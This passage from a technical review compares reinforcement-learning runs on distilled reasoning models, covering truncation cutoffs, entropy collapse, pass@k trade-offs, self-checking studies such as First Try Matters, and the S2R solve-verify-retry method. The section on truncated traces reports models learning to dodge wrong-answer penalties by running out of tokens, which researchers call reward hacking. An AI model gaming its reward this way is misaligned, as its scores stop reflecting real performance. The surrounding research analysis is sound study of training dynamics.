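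Skywork's summary reports that the average score over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 43.6% to 57.5% at 7B and from 57.8% to 72.8% at 32B. The final averages match the detailed results, but the starting averages do not. The students' individual starting scores average 44.1% and 63.0%, so the gains are 13.4 points at 7B and 9.8 at 32B, rather than the 13.9 and 15.0 in the summary. On the detailed scores, the larger student gained less than the smaller one, as expected for a model with fewer errors left to remove.

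Even so, the 7B model gained 14.7 points on AIME 2024, more than three times as much as Sky-T1-mini. The number of training steps is probably an important reason, since an earlier Skywork run on the 7B student was still improving on AIME after more than 1,000 steps. The Skywork-OR1 and Sky-T1-mini runs also differ in their data, algorithm, filtering and evaluation settings, which may also contribute to the gap.

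### Three larger runs on the 1.5B student

Researchers have run the most experiments on the smallest distilled model. Luo, Tan and colleagues trained it on about 40,000 competition problems to make DeepScaleR. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning at this size would take at least 70,000 hours on A100 GPUs. They reduced this to 3,800 hours by starting from a distilled model and raising the token cutoff in stages, from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000.

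DeepScaleR's success led other teams to add further stages, schedules and penalties. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) removed most of these. It used standard GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, a constant learning rate, a fixed cutoff of about 16,000 tokens and no reference penalty, and it did not filter problems by difficulty. Its only addition was DAPO's wider upper clipping limit. The run lasted 4,380 steps, about 15 days on 32 GPUs, and generated almost nine million rollouts.

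He, Qu and colleagues tested all the 1.5B models with the same scripts on nine mathematics benchmarks. The original student averaged 37.7%, DeepScaleR 44.9% and JustRL 54.9%. ProRL-V2, a more elaborate model that used about twice as much computation as JustRL, averaged 53.1%. Training a second distilled 1.5B model, OpenMath-Nemotron, with JustRL's settings raised its average from 56.7% to 64.3%.

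These comparisons are stronger evidence than AIME 2024 scores alone, because Hochlehnert and colleagues could not distinguish such gains from run-to-run variation on that benchmark. In the JustRL tests, DeepScaleR and JustRL both beat the student on all nine benchmarks, with 32 samples per problem on the small benchmarks.

ZR1-1.5B, from the company Zyphra, belongs to the same family, but Zyphra trained the 1.5B student with PRIME, which adds a learned process reward to the answer reward. The training set had 400,000 mathematics and 25,000 programming samples. Zyphra reports that the model nearly matches DeepScaleR on competition mathematics with much shorter traces. On part of LiveBench, a general benchmark, it used 60% fewer tokens than the original student and 53.5% fewer than DeepScaleR. The process reward may have contributed to both results, so they are weak evidence about what the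 answer reward does by itself.

### A run for $42

Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, asked how much a small budget could achieve. They trained the 1.5B student with GRPO on four A40 GPUs for at most 24 hours, at a cost of about $42, and sampled six rollouts per problem. They did three experiments:

- The first used 18,615 hard problems, a cutoff of 4,096 tokens, and rewards for the correct answer and for the required format. AMC accuracy rose from 63% to 70% within 100 steps.
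- For the second, they mixed easy and hard problems, 7,000 in all, and lowered the cutoff to 3,584 tokens. AMC accuracy reached 80%.
- In the third, they kept this mixture but scaled the answer reward by length, so that short correct solutions scored highest. AMC accuracy reached 72.5%.

The third model also scored 46.7% on AIME 2024, above DeepScaleR's published 43.1%, but that result is fragile. It corresponds to 14 problems out of 30, while the other two models solved 9 each, and all of Dang and Ngo's AIME and AMC scores are consistent with a single answer per problem. They also chose the checkpoints at 50 or 100 steps, where the benchmark curves were near their peaks. On the much larger MATH500, none of the three runs gained more than about two and a half points. The experiments are more useful for showing how training failed after the first 100 steps.

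| Model | Student | Steps | Cutoff in tokens | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1-mini | 7B | 148 | 8K, 16K | +4 points |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 7B | 1,320 | 16K, 32K | 55.5 → 70.2 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 32B | 1,000 | 16K, 24K | 72.9 → 82.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.5B | 1,750 | 8K, 16K, 24K | 29.9 → 40.2 |
| JustRL | 1.5B | 4,380 | 16K | 29.9 → 52.6 |
| Dang and Ngo, three models | 1.5B | 50 to 100 | about 4K | 28.8 → 30.0, 30.0 and 46.7 |

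The DeepScaleR row gives the scores from the JustRL tests.

### Higher scores without a reward for checking

These runs reward a correct final answer however the model reaches it, so their gains alone do not show that the models check their work better. Skywork-OR1-7B's improvement on AIME could come entirely from its first candidate answer being right more often, or it could come from rechecks that fix more wrong candidates or change fewer right ones to wrong ones.

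Trace lengths narrow the possible explanations a little. At the start of the JustRL run, the model wrote about 8,000 tokens per response. By step 1,000 this had fallen to between 4,000 and 5,000, with no length penalty, and accuracy kept rising. Since responses became about half as long, more checking is unlikely to explain the gain. Better first attempts could explain it, and so could fewer but more useful checks. Separating the two requires finding the first candidate answer in each trace, as *First Try Matters* did.

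### Truncated traces

A trace that reaches the cutoff has no final answer, so it scores 0 even if the model was on the way to a correct one. Distilled students often reach the cutoff. DeepSeek's 7B student writes about 12,500 tokens per AIME problem when allowed 32,000. He, Liu and colleagues started an earlier run, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, with a cutoff of 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of the training traces reached it.

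The team's analysis splits the expected reward on a problem into two factors:

expected reward = (share of traces that finish) × (accuracy of the traces that finish)

Training can increase the share of traces that finish or the accuracy of those that do. If 60% of traces finish and 70% of those are correct, the expected reward is 0.42. If the model learns to finish 90% of the time, the reward rises to 0.54 even if accuracy on finished traces drops to 60%. Similarly, in the first 100 steps of the Skywork run, the overall reward rose because fewer traces hit the cutoff, even though the accuracy of finished traces fell sharply. That accuracy began to recover only later.

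A tight cutoff therefore discourages wasteful checks, but it also gives no credit for slow, useful ones. Under an 8,000-token limit, two rollouts might both reach the correct answer after 7,000 tokens. One stops there and scores 1. The other spends 1,500 more tokens on a recheck, hits the limit and scores 0. Without the cutoff, both would get the same reward. With it, long rechecks of correct answers become less likely. But a rollout that has a wrong answer after 7,000 tokens and needs another 1,500 to fix it also scores 0, the same as if it had never looked for the error.

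The Skywork team tried to remove this effect by ignoring truncated traces. The strictest version excluded them from both the group's baseline and the update. Finished traces became more accurate, as intended, but the share of truncated traces grew and overall training accuracy fell. The model could now avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by running out of space, which He, Liu and colleagues regard as a form of reward hacking. Ignoring truncated traces brought no benefit when the team tested the models with room for 32,000 tokens, so they went back to scoring such traces as 0.

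They raised the cutoff in stages, as DeepScaleR's developers had done. After the 8,000-token stage, the average AIME trace had fallen from 12,500 tokens to 5,400, and the model was about as accurate as the original student when both could use 32,000 tokens. Accuracy and trace length then both rose under the longer cutoffs. In a controlled comparison on the 7B student, a run that switched from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at step 540 reached the same AIME accuracy, about 60%, as a run that used 16,000 throughout. The staged run took roughly 100 fewer hours over 1,000 steps.

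This may also explain part of Sky-T1-mini's modest gain. Four-fifths of its training steps used an 8,000-token cutoff, and in the Skywork run the stage with that cutoff mostly taught the model to write less.

### Runs that got worse

Dang and Ngo's three runs all improved quickly and then deteriorated. In the first, AMC accuracy fell below 60% after 200 steps, which was below its starting level, and MATH500 accuracy dropped to 80%. Traces shrank from nearly 4,000 tokens to about 3,000 and then grew again, and the outputs contained unreadable passages and text in other languages. The second run declined after 150 to 200 steps. For the third, Dang and Ngo added an instruction to reply only in English. The length-scaled reward kept output lengths steadier, but mixed-language text still appeared after 200 steps.

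Dang and Ngo blame the short cutoff, the difficulty of the problems and the multilingual model they started from. The cutoff is a plausible cause. In the JustRL run, the same student began with responses of about 8,000 tokens, twice what Dang and Ngo allowed, so many of their rollouts must have scored 0 just for being too long. But their setup also differs from JustRL's in its rewards, data, reference penalty and number of rollouts, and no experiment isolates the cause.

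Training data can also cause a run to fail, even if it worked well before. When the Skywork team trained an early 32B version on DeepScaleR's problems, AIME accuracy rose slightly, then dropped sharply to its starting level after 300 steps. Their own mixture, which contained harder and more varied problems, did not cause this drop. A set that suits a 1.5B model may contain too few problems that a 32B student sometimes gets wrong. Errors in the answer key mattered less. Adding problems with doubtful reference answers slowed early learning a little but made a negligible difference over 900 steps.

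Skywork dropped the reference penalty from all its released models, although the penalty might seem to protect against such drift. In the second stage of a 7B run, even a small penalty pulled the model back towards the original student, and AIME accuracy hardly improved.

The JustRL run trained for more than 4,000 steps without a collapse. He, Qu and colleagues then tried two common additions, each for over 3,000 steps. A penalty on responses that came within 4,000 tokens of the cutoff lowered the plateau on AIME 2024 from 55% to 50%. Adding a more tolerant answer checker as well, meant to accept correct answers in unusual notation, lowered it to 45%. This second drop is surprising because the tolerant checker should make fewer mistakes. The researchers suggest that strict formatting demands might force the model to be more precise, but they did not test this. Each variant was a single run,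 and they say they cannot tell whether the settings, the data or the answer checker made the basic recipe stable.

### Loss of variety

Many of these teams watch the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model always continues the same way. In Skywork's early experiments, entropy often fell rapidly towards zero, a failure known as entropy collapse. The rollouts in a group are then nearly identical, so there is little to compare and accuracy stops improving.

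When He, Liu and colleagues made two or four updates from each batch of rollouts, entropy collapsed within a few steps and test accuracy stalled. With one update per batch, entropy declined slowly and final accuracy was higher. Quadrupling the batch size did not prevent the collapse with four updates per batch. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, entropy started very low or fell to near zero within about 100 steps. A temperature of 1.0, which makes the rollouts more random, gave better results in the long run.

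A direct remedy is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, but a fixed coefficient proved hard to tune. At 0.0001, entropy still fell towards zero, and at 0.0005 or more it eventually shot up and the model broke down. Skywork-OR1 therefore adjusted the coefficient at every step, increasing it when entropy was below a target of 0.2 and decreasing it when entropy was above. Raising the upper clipping limit also helped, but only within a narrow range. In a 7B run with four updates per batch, limits of 1.25 and 1.265 worked, while DAPO's value of 1.28 made entropy rise sharply and brought no improvement. JustRL also used 1.28 with four updates per batch, but its entropy stayed between 1.0 and 1.6, so the right limit evidently depends on the model and the data.

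Entropy measures variation in individual tokens, and a model can vary its wording while always using the same method. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, is more informative about retries. If a model could recognise its correct solutions perfectly and each retry were a fresh sample, its accuracy with k attempts in total would be exactly pass@k.

Reinforcement learning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a model might have a 60% success rate on half of the problems in a test and 10% on the other half, which gives a pass@1 of 35% and a pass@16 of 91%. If training changes those success rates to 95% and 2%, pass@1 rises to 48.5% but pass@16 falls to 64%, because the model now rarely solves the harder problems. With a perfect checker and one retry, the original model would score 51.5% and the trained one 51.9%, so nearly all of the benefit of training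 would disappear.

An answer reward can produce this effect because it only reinforces solutions that the model samples. If the model solves a problem by a common method in 40% of rollouts and by an unusual one in 2%, a group of eight rollouts will contain the common method about three times on average, and 85% of groups will not contain the unusual one. Most updates therefore make the common method more likely, which tends to make the unusual one less likely. This does no harm on that problem, but the unusual method may be the only one that works on a harder problem.

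Cao and colleagues measured pass@k at each training stage of Sky-T1-7B. SFT on long traces clearly raised it on both AIME and AMC. On AMC, the reinforcement-learning stages mainly increased pass@1 and reduced the variety of solutions for k from 4 to 32, but on AIME the final RLOO stage improved pass@k overall. In their experiments with different amounts of QwQ traces, RLOO helped most when k was small. The test sets are small, so the details of these curves are uncertain, but the larger benefit at small k appeared repeatedly.

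Students on a Stanford course saw a similar trade-off in a 0.5B model that was not a distilled reasoning model. The model had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target number. RLOO raised pass@1 from 0.354 to 0.598, while pass@16 fell from 0.800 to 0.740. The students did a single run and tested on 50 problems, so the fall amounts to three problems. They later raised pass@1 to 0.680 and pass@16 to 0.840 by adding guidance from a larger teacher and a stronger entropy bonus.

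Skywork's and JustRL's published scores are averages of single attempts, so they do not show whether these much longer runs reduced pass@k. Zyphra measured pass@k for ZR1-1.5B, and the model's pass@16 on AIME 2024 was higher than the pass@1 of DeepSeek's 70B student. But pass@16 counts a problem as solved when any of 16 answers matches the key. To reach the same accuracy when submitting one answer, the 1.5B model would have to pick out the correct answer without the key, and its training did not reward that.

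## Better first attempts or better checking: the First Try Matters analysis

The October 2025 paper *First Try Matters* separates better first attempts from better checking by finding every point in a trace where the model reaches an answer. It attributes nearly all of the improvement from answer rewards to better first answers. The evidence is good for text after a complete answer, but the method leaves out checks the model makes before reaching one.

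### Finding the answers inside a trace

The researchers used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to extract candidate answers from the trace. Given the problem and the trace with its lines numbered, the model listed each line that stated the requested answer or was one trivial step away from it. For example, if a problem asks for the remainder when N is divided by 1,000, the line "N = 2016" counts as the answer 16. The model did not solve the problem or judge the answers. A rule-based program then compared each candidate answer with the answer key.

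The text between two consecutive candidates counts as one reflection. It is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, corrective if a wrong answer becomes correct, and harmful if a correct answer becomes wrong. A reflection can also replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and a trace contains the candidates 15, 15, 12 and 12. The first reflection is confirmatory even though the answer is wrong, the second is corrective, and the third is confirmatory.

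Human reviewers looked at 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted about 94% of them. Using a different extractor model or prompt hardly changed where the first answers appeared. But the extractor was also prompted to include restatements, so if a model writes "the answer is 12" and then "therefore, 12", the second statement counts as a confirmatory reflection even though the model checked nothing. The method therefore overstates how often models check their work and find nothing wrong.

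### What happens after the first answer

The study covered eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students. Each produced 3,427 traces on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, OlympiadBench and MATH500. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the earlier answer, and usually less than 2% corrected it. Text after the first answer made up 15% of the tokens from the 7B student and 41% of the tokens from Magistral Small, one of the larger models. This text raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model.

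The results differ greatly between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The table shows the accuracy of first and final answers for the two students and for R1-0528, a later version of R1.

| Benchmark | 7B student: first → final | 8B student: first → final | R1-0528: first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 53.3 → 52.1 | 52.5 → 53.3 | 89.6 → 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.8 → 35.4 | 33.1 → 34.3 | 85.8 → 86.2 |
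| AMC | 76.4 → 79.2 | 81.0 → 81.6 | 96.4 → 95.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 59.0 → 64.3 | 60.7 → 67.4 | 78.4 → 82.6 |
| MATH500 | 85.2 → 90.8 | 84.4 → 89.0 | 95.2 → 98.4 |

On MATH500, the 7B student's error rate fell from 14.8% on the first answer to 9.2% on the final answer, a reduction of more than a third. This is compatible with only a tiny share of reflections being corrective, because most reflections start from a correct answer. But part of the gain may be a measurement error. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the model appears to have fixed a wrong first attempt. About 6% of candidate answers are in doubt, so such cases could explain a good part of the 5.6-point gain.

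The models also reflected more on the easier benchmark, where they had fewer mistakes to fix. They averaged 5.6 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME 2024. The 7B student was an exception, with averages of 2.5 and 3.5.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

The researchers then compared two models before and after reinforcement learning with answer rewards. The first was DeepSeek's 32B student, which MiroMind AI trained into MiroMind-M1-RL-32B. Better first answers raised its average accuracy by 4.6 points, and reflections added 0.3. The second was a 7B model that MiroMind had distilled from 719,000 R1 traces. Better first answers raised its average accuracy by 7.7 points, and reflections added 0.1. First answers thus account for 94% of the gain at 32B and 99% at 7B.

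This way of splitting the gain can understate improvements in checking, because a model with better first answers has fewer errors left to fix. Suppose first answers are correct 75% of the time and later text adds 3 points, which makes up for 12% of the wrong first answers. If training raises these figures to 80% and 3.3 points, the later text makes up for 16.5%, and the remaining errors are probably harder to fix. The 0.3-point increase could therefore come from noticeably better checking, even though it adds little to final accuracy.

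Both pairs come from one training project, which Li, Xiao and colleagues describe in *MiroMind-M1* (2025). Four of the six *First Try Matters* researchers also worked on it. The project's reward had two features that might discourage rechecking. It subtracted a penalty equal to the share of the trace inside a detected repeating loop, which should mainly affect literal repetition. Like Skywork's reward, it also gave 0 to traces that ran past a cutoff, which started at 16,000 tokens and rose to 32,000 for the 7B model and 49,000 for the 32B model. Reflections might have contributed more under a different reward.

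Experiments on models that were not distilled provide some independent support. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models with answer rewards and found that the models' responses did not become noticeably longer or richer in words such as "wait". The responses did improve in other ways. Training the original 1.5B model on correct responses from its reinforcement-learned version raised MATH500 accuracy from 62.6% to 74.2%, while training it on its own correct responses raised accuracy only to 63.4%.

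### Imitating corrections

*First Try Matters* also tests whether SFT can teach models to correct themselves, in two experiments on two ordinary chat models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the first, the researchers took traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times and built six training sets from them, cutting the traces off after the first candidate answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces contained fewer problems.

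Cutting the training traces from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B at the sixth candidate answer instead of the first raised accuracy by 4.05 points. First answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflections for 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. With R1's traces, reflections accounted for 1.15 of the 3.8 points gained. The researchers suggest that extra reflections in the traces show a model more ways of solving each problem, which improves its first attempts.

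The second experiment varied the share of training traces that contain a successful correction. The researchers collected about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace that fixed a wrong answer and a trace that only confirmed a correct one, then built five training sets with different proportions of each. In the table, the fix rate is the chance that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a correct one.

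| Traces with a correction | Llama: fix rate | Llama: accuracy | Qwen: fix rate | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

Neither measure rose with the share of corrections, possibly because SFT trains a model to reproduce the mistake in each trace as well as the correction. RLOO and GRPO have a similar weakness because they assign a single advantage to the whole rollout.

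### Stopping after the first answer

If later text rarely changes the answer, a model could stop early and save tokens. To test this, the researchers trained a 1.7B model to detect candidate answers as they appeared and stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. This saved 29.9% of tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. This 3.8-point drop is close to the 3.5 points that later text had added to Qwen3-8B's accuracy, as measured with the extractor.

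Given only the problem, a second 1.7B model predicted whether a trace would contain a successful correction. When it predicted one, the system waited for the third candidate. This reduced the loss to 2.9 points while still saving 24.5% of tokens. Other settings ranged from a 1-point loss with a 12% saving to an 8.1-point loss with a 40.7% saving.

Stopping early lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.9 points. The model had been getting 15.3% of answers wrong, so this increased its errors by about a fifth. Reflections that only confirm an earlier answer often waste tokens, but nobody can tell in advance exactly which ones those will be.

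### Checks before the first answer

If a model makes a sign error halfway through a derivation, notices it, and reaches the correct answer, *First Try Matters* counts this as a correct first attempt with no correction. Getting better at such checks would show up as better first answers, so the comparison before and after reinforcement learning cannot rule out that the models learned to check better.

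*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted rechecks anywhere in the trace for four models, including DeepSeek's 7B student, using GPT-5 to label each step. Roughly 5% to 15% of rechecks found an error, and the rest only confirmed earlier work. That is several times the usual share of corrective reflections after a first answer, although many of the errors were in intermediate results and might not have affected the final answer. The team then suppressed rechecks that resembled past useless ones, which cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

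Correction also seems to work better before the first answer than after it. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) inserted prompts pointing out an early error into Qwen3-8B's traces. During the first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it changed the wording but kept the faulty logic 64.2% of the time and refused to make a correction 31.1% of the time, which leaves about 5% for actual corrections. By then the model had built more text on the error, which may partly explain the difference.

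Jiang and colleagues also found that alternative solutions after the first were often harmful. Among cases on AIME 2025 where the first and later solutions were not both correct, DeepSeek's 7B student followed a correct first solution with a wrong one 18.3% of the time, and a wrong one with a correct one only 4.3% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with *First Try Matters*, where the same student gained 1.6 points on the same benchmark after its first answer. The results probably differ because Jiang and colleagues compare whole solutions, and a model can still submit its first answer after a failed alternative.

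Another approach is to stop the model from writing words such as "wait". *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that this often helped on general reasoning tests. On BIG-Bench Hard, a 1.5B model's pass@1 rose from 28.0% to 33.1%. Results in mathematics were unstable, and the paper suggests that suppressing these words can remove useful checks as well as redundant ones. In theory, a model can benefit from checking without being very good at it. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified step-by-step task, that rejecting and redoing steps raises accuracy as long as the rates of accepting wrong steps and rejecting correct ones stay within certain bounds.

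### When reconsidering helps

Reconsidering may help most when the model is uncertain. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined over a million traces produced during GRPO training by Qwen2.5 and Llama models, none of which were distilled reasoning models. The models changed strategy partway through only about 6% of traces, and these traces were usually less accurate than the rest. The changes did not become more frequent as training went on.

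The results were better when the researchers prompted the model to reconsider. They queried it a second time with the added line "Wait, we need to reconsider". They report a gain of 8.41 points on MATH500 for the most uncertain fifth of cases, those where the first response had the highest entropy. But the high-entropy first attempts may also tend to be unlucky ones, and then even a plain second sample would do better on average.

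Prompted reflection shows a similar pattern in other settings. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that reflection tends to help when most of the model's candidate answers are wrong and to hurt when most are right. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised every model's pass rate on an open-ended writing task, but about 85% of the attempts repeated the same kind of failure. Reasoning models gained no more than the others. A second attempt can therefore improve results even when the model has not identified what went wrong.

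The timing of reflection also matters. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, 2026) raises and lowers the probability of reflection words in cycles during generation, which improved the accuracy of 1.5B to 14B models on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

The largest reported gains come from training a model to revise its own wrong traces. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to match the next-token predictions of a copy that had seen the correct solution. When this copy stayed frozen, it assigned a 94.5% probability to stopping at the end of a wrong response. The team therefore updated the copy along with the model and trained the model on shortened versions of its correct responses. The 8B model reached 66.0% on four competition benchmarks, nearly 36 points above the version with a frozen copy. Giving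 the frozen version a longer output limit did not close the gap.

This suggests that dense feedback on wrong traces can teach a model something about revision that imitating finished corrections did not. But the results do not separate first answers from later ones. The team also ran Qwen3 with its long-reasoning mode turned off, so the training may partly have restored a skill the model already had with that mode on.

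### Predicting correctness from internal activity

A model's written checks may not use all the information it has. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity, to predict the model's final answers to multiple-choice questions. On easy questions, the probe could often predict R1's answer long before another language model could infer it from the trace. On hard questions, the probe and the other model improved at about the same rate over the course of the trace.

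DeepSeek's students behaved differently from R1 even on the easier questions. For the 1.5B student, the probe started near chance and became accurate only in the second half of the trace, so small students seem to need more of their written reasoning to reach an answer. In R1's traces, rechecks and changes of direction were about twice as frequent per step when the probe was not confident throughout, so they are not just stylistic. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The First Impression Problem* that models also tend to reflect excessively when their reasoning conflicts with an unwritten guess they made on first reading the question.

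These probes predict the model's choice, whether or not it is correct. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct, using five DeepSeek students from 1.5B to 70B and one other model. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and recorded the model's internal activity after each intermediate answer. For the 8B student on MATH problems, the probe scored a correct answer higher than a wrong one 84% of the time. For the 32B student on AIME, the figure was over 90%.

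The team then ended the 8B student's reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% of tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens. The student had often kept writing after the probe gave its answer a high chance of being correct, which suggests that the student made poor use of its own information.

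Zhang and colleagues did not ask the students for a written verdict, so their experiment does not directly show that internal activity predicts correctness better than a written check would. The probe also had the advantage of training on correctness labels, while DeepSeek's students had only imitated text. And because its data covered many different problems, it could do fairly well just by recognizing easy ones. Still, a probe on the 8B student was much more accurate than one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model of the same size and family. Imitating R1's traces may therefore have strengthened the internal signal of correctness, although that training did not reward the student for judging its answers.

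## A solve, verify and retry loop trained with leave-one-out: S2R

In an ordinary trace, a check can appear anywhere or not at all, which makes it hard to reward. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the check a fixed place by training models to solve, verify and retry in a loop. The models first learn this loop through SFT on a few thousand constructed traces. Reinforcement learning then rewards either the last solution alone or every solution and verdict.

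S2R appeared in February 2025, the same month as Sky-T1-mini, and both use RLOO. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. None of these is a distilled reasoning model, although DeepSeek made its distilled 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### The loop and its first traces

A response is a sequence of complete solutions, each followed by a written check that ends in a verdict, which a text-matching program extracts. The response should end after a "correct" verdict and continue with a new solution after an "incorrect" one. The last solution counts as the model's answer. The model generates the whole response without further prompts, so its failed attempts remain in its context when it retries.

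To build examples, Ma and colleagues sampled five responses from each model to each of the 12,000 problems in the MATH training set. They sorted the problems into four levels by how often the model solved them, and built traces with one solution for the easiest level and up to four for the hardest. Every solution except the last is one of the model's own wrong answers, followed by the words "Wait, let me recheck my solution", a check that rejects the answer, and a new attempt. The last solution is correct and is followed by a check that confirms it. This produced 3,111 traces for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4,366 for Qwen2-7B and 4,614 for Llama.

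GPT-4 wrote the checks and GPT-4o polished them, and the team discarded any check whose verdict disagreed with the answer key. The models therefore still imitate a stronger model, mainly in how they check solutions.

Plain SFT on these traces would also train the model to make the mistakes in them. The team therefore masked the wrong solutions from the loss, so the model saw them as context but was trained only on the checks, the final correct solution and the end marker. The lack of such a mask may have hurt the correction experiment in *First Try Matters*, which found no benefit from imitating corrections.

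### Two rewards for the same response

The team trained each model with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems, leaving out those that were very easy or very hard for that model after SFT. Each run lasted 500 steps, with four rollouts per problem.

The outcome-level method is RLOO with a reward of +1 if the last solution is correct and −1 otherwise. Using −1 instead of 0 only doubles the advantages. A penalty discourages drift from the SFT model.

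The process-level method rewards each solution and each check separately. A solution gets +1 if it is correct, a check gets +1 if its verdict agrees with the answer key, and either gets −1 otherwise. The baseline for a step is the average reward of all steps with the same history of rewards. All first solutions share one baseline because nothing precedes them. A second solution that follows a wrong answer and a correct rejection has the history (−1, +1), so the method compares it only with other second solutions that have that history.

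Take a response in which the first solution is wrong, the check catches the error, the second solution is right and the second check approves it. For the outcome method, suppose that two of the other three rollouts end correctly. Their average reward is 1/3, so the advantage is +0.67 for every token. For the process method, suppose that 70% of first solutions are correct, checks catch 60% of wrong first solutions, 30% of retries after a caught error succeed, and checks approve 90% of those successful retries. Leaving out the drift penalty, the advantages are:

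| Step | Outcome: advantage | Process: reward | Process: baseline | Process: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong first solution | +0.67 | −1 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Verdict "incorrect" | +0.67 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Right second solution | +0.67 | +1 | −0.4 | +1.4 |
| Verdict "correct" | +0.67 | +1 | +0.8 | +0.2 |

The outcome method reinforces the wrong first solution because the response ended with a correct answer. Over many rollouts, training still discourages wrong first solutions, since responses that contain them end correctly less often. But this effect weakens as the model gets better at retrying. The process method always penalizes the wrong solution, and it gives the most credit to the steps that were least likely to succeed.

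The two rewards can also favour different verdicts. Suppose a solution has a 40% chance of being correct and a single retry would have a 30% chance. The process reward favours "incorrect", because that verdict is right 60% of the time. The outcome reward favours "correct", because stopping succeeds 40% of the time and retrying only 30%. Outcome training therefore teaches the model when to stop, which is related to judging correctness but different from it.

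The process method has two weaknesses of its own. A verdict gets no credit for what follows it, so a correct rejection earns the same reward whether or not the retry succeeds. The baseline also mixes problems of different difficulty, so the first solution to an easy problem gets a positive advantage even if the model always solves that problem, whereas RLOO would give it zero advantage.

### What each stage added

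The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks: MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC, OlympiadBench, GSM8K, a set of college problems and a set from the Chinese university entrance exam. For comparison, the last column shows each model trained on the same number of traces from QwQ, without reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before training | SFT on constructed traces | SFT, then outcome reward | SFT, then process reward | SFT on QwQ traces |
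|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 39.5 |

*S2R*'s headline result is a rise from 51.0% to 81.6% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all of which comes from SFT. RLOO then adds 2.8 points, or 14 problems out of 500.

The averages make reinforcement learning look more effective than it was. Each score rests on one answer per problem, because the team used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. AMC has only 40 problems but counts as much in the average as the college set, which has 2,818. Outcome training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AMC score from 60.0% to 77.5%, and this gain of seven problems accounts for 2.5 of the 3.1 points gained on average.

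On the five larger tests, which exclude AMC and AIME, outcome training changed the average score by +0.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, −0.6 for Qwen2-7B and +3.2 for Llama. Process training changed it by +1.1, +0.4 and +1.8, in the same order. After outcome training, all three models solved five to seven more AMC problems, so those gains are probably not all luck. But only Llama clearly improved on the larger tests. Qwen2-7B's score on college problems fell from 41.1% to 34.7% after outcome training, a loss of about 180 problems.

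Llama was the weakest of the three models after SFT and gained more from the outcome reward. This does not fit Ma and colleagues' suggestion that process rewards suit weaker models and outcome rewards suit stronger ones. The team also tested offline versions of both methods, which train on responses sampled in advance. For the two Qwen models, all four offline averages were within 1.2 points of the matching online averages. The experiments therefore do not establish that either reward is better.

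The comparison with QwQ traces matters most for distilled models. Constructed traces were slightly better than QwQ traces for the two Qwen models and 2.8 points worse for Llama. After outcome training, Llama was only 0.8 points ahead of the version that had just imitated QwQ. The team did not apply reinforcement learning to the models trained on QwQ traces, so *S2R* does not show whether explicit verdicts and retries are a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a teacher's long traces.

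### A low starting score

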